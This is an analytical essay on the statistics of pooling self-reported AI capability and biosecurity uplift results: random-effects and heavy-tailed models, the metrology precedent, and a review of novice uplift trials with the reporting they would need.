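Analysts can run most of these methods in R, a free statistical programming language. Beath's metaplus package fits the normal model, the model with Student-t true values and the mixture. Wang and colleagues have published code for tMeta, which took 0.03 seconds on the hip-fracture data, compared with 79 seconds for metaplus's Student-t model and 364 seconds for its mixture. The robustmeta package, from Noma, Sugasawa and Furukawa's *Robust Inference for Meta-Analysis with Influential Outlying Studies* (2023), implements the density power divergence method and chooses α from the data. The rlm function in the MASS package computes Tukey's estimator. Speed hardly matters with seven reports, but a faster method makes it easier to repeat the analysis from many starting points.

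### The precedent from measurement laboratories

National measurement laboratories provide the closest working precedent for pooling self-reports. In key comparisons, laboratories from different countries test how well their measurement standards agree (Possolo, Koepke and colleagues, *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons*, 2021). Each laboratory submits a value and its own statement of uncertainty, much as a developer publishes a score and a standard error. Sedransk, Rukhin and Toman connect the statistical methods for these comparisons directly to meta-analysis in *Statistics in Metrology* (2007).

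Laboratories often disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow. *Interlaboratory consensus building* (2021) explains that this excess scatter suggests their calculations omit some sources of error. Specialists call the resulting uncertainty "dark uncertainty", and τ measures it in the random-effects model. The gravitational constant is a well-known case. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) discusses how experiments can state small uncertainties even though their results are widely scattered. In AI tests, an untested choice of scaffold would be a typical source of dark uncertainty.

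Ignoring dark uncertainty leads to false precision. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Titanic overconfidence* that the semiconductor industry risks this mistake. An industry roadmap set a target of measuring line widths to within 0.17 nanometres and advised combining different measurement methods to reach it. Related studies used statistical models that require the methods to agree, although they often disagree. If we make the same assumption about the seven AI reports by setting τ to zero in the normal model, the 95% interval runs from 37.2% to 41.7% and contains only one of the seven results.

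The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a free online tool for combining such results, the NIST Consensus Builder (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual*, 2020). Users can choose the DerSimonian–Laird method, a Bayesian random-effects model or a linear pool, which averages the laboratories' probability distributions without identifying which laboratory is wrong. With equal weights, the seven AI reports give a pool with a large peak near 43%, a small one at 15% and a 95% interval from about 12 to 51%. The pool is too wide to be a good estimate of μ, but it clearly shows that the reports disagree.

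NIST's newer Decision Tree helps analysts choose a method based on whether the results agree and whether their scatter looks symmetric and normal. Possolo presented it to an international measurement committee in June 2025, using comparisons of liquid density and viscosity as examples (*NIST Decision Tree for Consensus Building*).

AI evaluators could also copy how laboratories report their results. In its guidance, the international committee for chemical measurement (CCQM, 2013) asks analysts to calculate a reference value and, for each laboratory, a "degree of equivalence", which is the laboratory's difference from the reference value, with an uncertainty. In the AI example, readers would see that the seventh tester was about 28 points below the Student-t estimate, even though its report had almost no effect on that estimate.

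The precedent applies best when several parties test the same AI model, because real differences in ability then don't add to the scatter.

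## What can be learned from the handful of results that exist?

A Student-t model needs values for ν, which sets how heavy the tails are, and τ, the spread between reports. Three to ten reports contain little information about τ and almost none about ν, so the pooled result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. The published trials of AI help in biology, the nearest thing to a set of results worth pooling, show how much the analyst's choices can affect the result.

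### How much a few reports reveal about ν and τ

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution and the reports have no chance error. This is the easiest case for estimating τ, because the standard deviation of the reports estimates it directly. Even so, with three reports the 95% interval for τ runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

Chance error in real reports can completely hide the spread between developers (τ). If there are three reports and τ is as large as the standard error, the usual estimate of τ is zero 39% of the time, and the analyst would then conclude that all the developers agree.

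ν is harder to estimate because it concerns rare reports. Under a Student-t distribution with ν = 4, only about 4% of reports fall more than 3 scale units from the centre, so about three-quarters of all sets of seven contain no such report. We can measure the evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the reports are under the Student-t distribution as under a normal distribution with the same variance. When the reports really do come from the Student-t, the logarithm of this ratio grows by an average of only 0.084 per report. Seven reports therefore typically favour the right distribution by 1.8 to 1, and that assumes the analyst already knows the centre and the scale.

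| Number of reports | 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of the estimate | Chance of estimating τ as zero when it equals the standard error | Typical evidence for ν = 4 over the normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 39% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.6 to 2.2 | 19% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 12% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 36 | 0.8 to 1.3 | under 1% | 20 to 1 |

An obvious outlier provides more evidence about the tails, though less than one might expect. In the earlier example with six reports near 43% and one of 15%, the data are only about eight times as probable under the best-fitting Student-t model with ν = 4 as under the best-fitting normal model. Seven reports are too few to firmly rule out either a large τ or heavy tails as the explanation for the outlier.

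### Fixed values and priors

Bayesian analysts can give ν a prior distribution instead of fixing it near 4 and checking other values. A common default is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 0.1, which has a mean of 20 and puts only 6% of the probability below 4. With seven reports, the estimated distribution of ν would stay close to this prior unless one report was far from the rest. An analyst who uses the default is therefore assuming fairly light tails, which is a poor assumption for hacking scores because they can depend on whether the testers remembered to provide a debugger.

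Fixing τ is riskier than fixing ν, because τ affects the pooled estimate's interval directly. In uplift trials, a τ of 0.22 on the log scale means that 95% of the true ratios lie within a factor of about 1.5 of the typical ratio, and a τ of 0.60 means that they lie within a factor of about 3.2. Analysts pooling log ratios often use a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, which puts the median of τ at 0.34 and gives it a 5% chance of exceeding 0.98.

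A better prior would come from the spread in earlier sets of similar studies. Medicine has thousands of meta-analyses to draw on, but no such collection exists for dangerous-capability tests, so the analyst has to borrow a prior from another field.

### A meta-analysis of one trial

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools. This effect is 0.174 on the log scale, with a standard error of about 0.08. Without borrowing information from other results, the chance of a true slowdown is about 98.5%.

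That figure applies to the programmers and projects in METR's trial. A September 2026 reanalysis instead estimated the average effect across similar trials, using a method and code from van Zwet, Wiecek and Gelman (2025). The spread between trials can't be estimated from only one trial, so it has to come from the prior. The reanalysis took its priors from two databases of randomised trials, in which the average spread was 0.22 for medicine and 0.31 for economics. The economics figure comes from only six meta-analyses of 33 studies in total.

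We can reproduce the main result with a simpler calculation. If τ is known and the analyst has no prior view of the average effect, the probability that AI tools slow programmers down on average is

Φ(0.174/√(0.08² + τ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 77% when τ is 0.22 and 71% when τ is 0.31. The reanalysis also allowed for uncertainty about τ itself, and its probabilities ranged from 66% to 79% across five priors. Near-certainty about one trial thus becomes a moderate probability about trials in general, and how moderate depends on which prior the analyst borrows.

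METR's data barely helped to choose between the priors. Even with the trial included, the average estimate of τ was 0.67 under a broad prior, 0.39 under the economic one and 0.29 under the medical one. With the economic prior, the 95% interval for the average effect ran from about 55% less time to 193% more. The distribution of possible average effects had heavy tails, mainly because τ was uncertain, much as uncertainty about a normal distribution's variance produces a Student-t distribution.

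The trial is too old to show how AI affects programmers now, but a developer that publishes a single uplift trial has the same statistical problem. A narrow interval around its result applies only to that trial, so it can't show how far another developer's result might differ.

### Uplift trials in biology

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). It was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

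In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience do biology lab work. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, all 153 participants worked on five laboratory tasks that used harmless materials and were chosen to represent the skills needed to make a virus.

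The trial's primary outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

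They then fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It predicts a ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) for a typical task of this kind that was not in the trial. By coincidence, both intervals end at 2.62. The model has only five tasks from which to estimate how much the effect of AI varies between tasks, and any pool of a few reports has the same difficulty. In cross-validation, it did only slightly better than a model that treated the tasks separately.

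Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 novices who worked only at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered questions from six test sets, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer design and coding tasks, and each typically did one task, either with or without AI. Overall, AI multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87).

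The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two earlier studies. In an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant benefit over the internet. A RAND exercise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. Anthropic's trials have found larger benefits, with ratios of about 2.0 to 2.5.

At least two more trials have appeared since May 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. Three groups of non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group had a language model from the start, one never had it, and one planned without it and then revised the plan with its help. Experts rated the plans without knowing which group had written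 them. The researchers confirmed a material benefit only for radiological plans.

A small trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared Beam with Kimi K3, another AI model. The difference was not statistically significant.

| Who ran the trial | Participants | Outcome | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 PhD-level experts, 50 students | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | +0.88 for experts, +0.25 for students; not significant |
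| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Viability of written plans | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Anthropic employees | Score for a written plan | 27% to 57%, a ratio of 2.1 |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | PhD-level biologists | Score on a virology planning task | Ratio of 1.97 |
| Anthropic, 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | PhD-level biologists | Score in a virology trial | 0.27 to 0.68, a ratio of 2.5 |
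| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Success at laboratory tasks | Ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) for the core tasks; 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) predicted for a typical task |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer tasks | Odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Non-experts | Expert ratings of written plans | Material benefit confirmed only for radiological plans |
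| Reflection, 2026 | A small number of novices | Score for a written plan, compared with another AI model | Not significant |

Only two rows of the table give a ratio with an interval, and neither comes from a developer's self-report. The research organisation Active Site ran the laboratory trial with partial funding from the Frontier Model Forum. Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio led the computer trial.

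### Two different kinds of ratio

Hong and colleagues' 1.42 is a risk ratio, which divides one success rate by another. Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer with AI by the odds without it. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review repeats this wording, but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is less than a fourfold increase.

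If p is the success rate without AI, we can convert an odds ratio to a risk ratio with

risk ratio = odds ratio/(1 − p + p × odds ratio)

With p at 5%, the odds ratio of 4.16 becomes a risk ratio of about 3.6, with an interval from 2.4 to 5.3.

Risk ratios and odds ratios are close when success is rare and move apart as it becomes common. In the laboratory trial's cell-culture task, 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group succeeded, giving a risk ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of 1.79. Even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been only 1.81. An odds ratio of 4.16 on that task would have meant a risk ratio of only about 1.5. Part of the apparent gap between the two trials therefore comes from how hard the tasks were without AI.

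The choice of measure can change which result looks largest. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, AI raised the average score on the Virology Capabilities Test from 0.051 to 0.277, and on a similar test about human pathogens from 0.104 to 0.413. The rise on the human pathogens test is larger in percentage points (31 against 23), but the rise on the Virology Capabilities Test is larger as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0).

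### Pooling the two trials anyway

Suppose an analyst pools the two risk ratios anyway. On the log scale, the laboratory trial's 1.42 is 0.351 with a standard error of 0.32, and the computer trial's 3.6 is 1.279 with a standard error of 0.20. Inverse-variance weighting gives the computer trial 72% of the weight and a pooled ratio of 2.8. Using the unconverted 4.16 also gives about 2.8, because its wider interval reduces its weight enough to offset the larger ratio.

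A pooled ratio of 2.8 is outside the laboratory trial's interval, which ends at 2.62. If the true ratios were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The true ratios probably differ, so the analyst needs a value for τ, which affects the answer considerably.

| Assumed τ | Pooled risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.9 |
| 0.22 (medical trials) | 2.6 | 1.6 to 4.1 |
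| 0.31 (economic trials) | 2.5 | 1.4 to 4.3 |
| 0.60 (estimated from these two trials) | 2.3 | 0.9 to 5.8 |

The last row treats 0.60 as known, but two trials are far too few to estimate it well. An interval that allows for this uncertainty, based on a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, runs from below 0.01 to above 800. The borrowed prior would therefore determine whether the analyst reported a clear benefit or an uncertain one.

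Heavy tails don't solve the problem, because with only two reports there is no majority to show which one is the outlier. If the standard errors were equal, both reports would be equally far from the centre, and a Student-t model would not give either more weight. Here the computer trial has the narrower interval, and for that reason alone the model, with ν = 4 and τ fixed at zero, moves the pooled ratio from 2.8 to 3.1 and halves the laboratory trial's share of the weight.

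A narrow interval is a poor reason to trust one trial over the other. The computer trial had fewer participants, and most of them typically did only one task, but the ten without science backgrounds each answered many questions. Asking each person more questions reduces one kind of chance error, but it doesn't show how a different group of people would have done.

The pooled ratio also depends on the choice of outcome. If the analyst uses the laboratory trial's primary result, 0.79, instead of the modelled 1.42, the pooled ratio with τ at zero rises to 3.1. It rises even though 0.79 is lower than 1.42, because the primary result has such a wide interval that it gets only about a tenth of the weight.

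### Laboratory work and computer tasks

Both trials could be right. They used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The tasks were very different. A novice can copy an AI's answer into a form, but has to carry out its laboratory instructions by hand and recognise when something has gone wrong. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

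AI may also have helped in the laboratory in ways that success rates barely reflect when hardly anyone finishes. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

However, laboratory tasks can include work done on a computer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of one of the five laboratory tasks, which began with a step that needed only a computer. The original study counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Hands-on skill was still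 an obstacle, but many participants had the wrong materials or method before that skill could make a difference.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly written prompts less well. A repeat of the trial with current models might well find a larger benefit. That difference alone would not be a good reason to treat the new result as an outlier.

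AI did not show a benefit on every computer task. On a long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues' participants scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so there was less for the AI to find. An omitted instruction and some refusals by the models also make that result harder to interpret. Even so, the ratios in this trial range from about 0.9 to more than 5, which is wider than the gap between the two trials' headline figures.

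An analyst could add a term to the model for whether a trial involved laboratory or computer work, as in a regression on test features. But with only one trial of each kind, the term would account for the whole gap between them, whatever its real cause, and no data would be left to estimate τ. The estimated difference would also be imprecise. The computer trial's ratio is about 2.5 times the laboratory trial's, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.3.

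### Which trials could be pooled

Laboratory trials with novices and an internet-only control group would all measure the same quantity, which is how much AI improves a novice's chance of success at the bench. At present, a pool would consist almost entirely of the trial by Hong and colleagues, because they describe earlier laboratory studies as either short or limited to ten participants or fewer. If precision is proportional to the number of participants, a ten-person pilot pooled with that trial would get about 6% of the weight.

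Pooling would be especially useful here because success is rare. If 6% of people succeed, a single trial would need about 780 people in each group to reach the computer trial's standard error of 0.20. That is about ten times the size of the laboratory trial, and no developer is likely to run one that large alone. Several developers could each run a smaller trial with the same tasks and pool the results.

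OpenAI, RAND, Anthropic and Amazon have all run planning trials with an internet-only control group. Their participants range from students to biologists with doctorates, their models date from 2023 to 2026, and each organization scored the plans differently. An analyst should at least separate experts from novices, since OpenAI's experts appeared to gain more than its students. This leaves very few trials in each group, and most of the ratios for experts come from one company. Anthropic's three ratios can't be read as a trend over time, because the participants and tasks changed along with the models.

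**Trials that compare one AI model with another.** Reflection's trial measures how much more Beam helps than Kimi K3. A ratio near 1 would be compatible with no benefit over the internet from either model, or with a large benefit from both. The analyst could link it to the other trials if someone also compared Kimi K3 with the internet:

ln(Beam/internet) = ln(Beam/Kimi K3) + ln(Kimi K3/internet)

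The variances add, so two comparisons with standard errors of 0.30 give a linked result with a standard error of 0.42. The two trials would also need similar tasks and participants.

The results published so far support separate estimates for novices in the laboratory and novices at a computer, each based mainly on one trial, but not a pooled estimate across developers, whether or not the error model is heavy-tailed.

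### What developers would have to report

The most useful change would be for developers to publish the results for each group instead of only the ratio between them. From "4 of 77 and 5 of 76", anyone can calculate a risk ratio, an odds ratio or a difference in percentage points, along with a standard error. For scores, the equivalent is the mean, the standard deviation and the number of people in each group. The standard error of the log ratio is then approximately

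√(SD₁²/(n₁m₁²) + SD₀²/(n₀m₀²))

where m is a group's mean score, n is its size, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the groups with and without AI.

Anthropic's trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a ratio of 2.1 against a limit of 2.8, but the precision of that estimate depends on the size of the groups. If each group had five people and scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the log ratio would be about 0.27, and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 1.2 to 3.6, which includes the limit. With 50 people in each group, the interval would run from 1.8 to 2.5. A meta-analysis would have to treat these two trials very differently, although both have a ratio of 2.1.

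Pooling would also require:

- **The primary outcome, chosen before the trial.** Otherwise a developer could choose between a 0.79 and a 1.42 after seeing both. Hong and colleagues registered their primary outcome in advance and labelled the later model as post hoc.
- **Who took part, and what the trial counted as one observation.** Gupta and colleagues' novices in biology had taken at least one relevant college course. Hong and colleagues allowed no more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience. If people worked in teams or answered many questions each, the standard error has to allow for that.
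- **What the control group could use.** Search engines now include AI answers, so "internet only" needs a definition. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally.
- **The model version, its safeguards and the participants' training.** Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. In the computer trial, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so better-trained users might have gained more.
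- **Shared contractors, scoring guides and graders.** Nemesys Insights worked on both the Amazon trial and the Reflection trial. If both used similar scoring guides, a flaw in the guide could affect both results.

Developers would also have to disclose trials whose results they don't publish. A public register could list each trial before it starts, with its model, planned size and primary outcome. This would let analysts count the missing results, and the register wouldn't need to contain sensitive biological detail.
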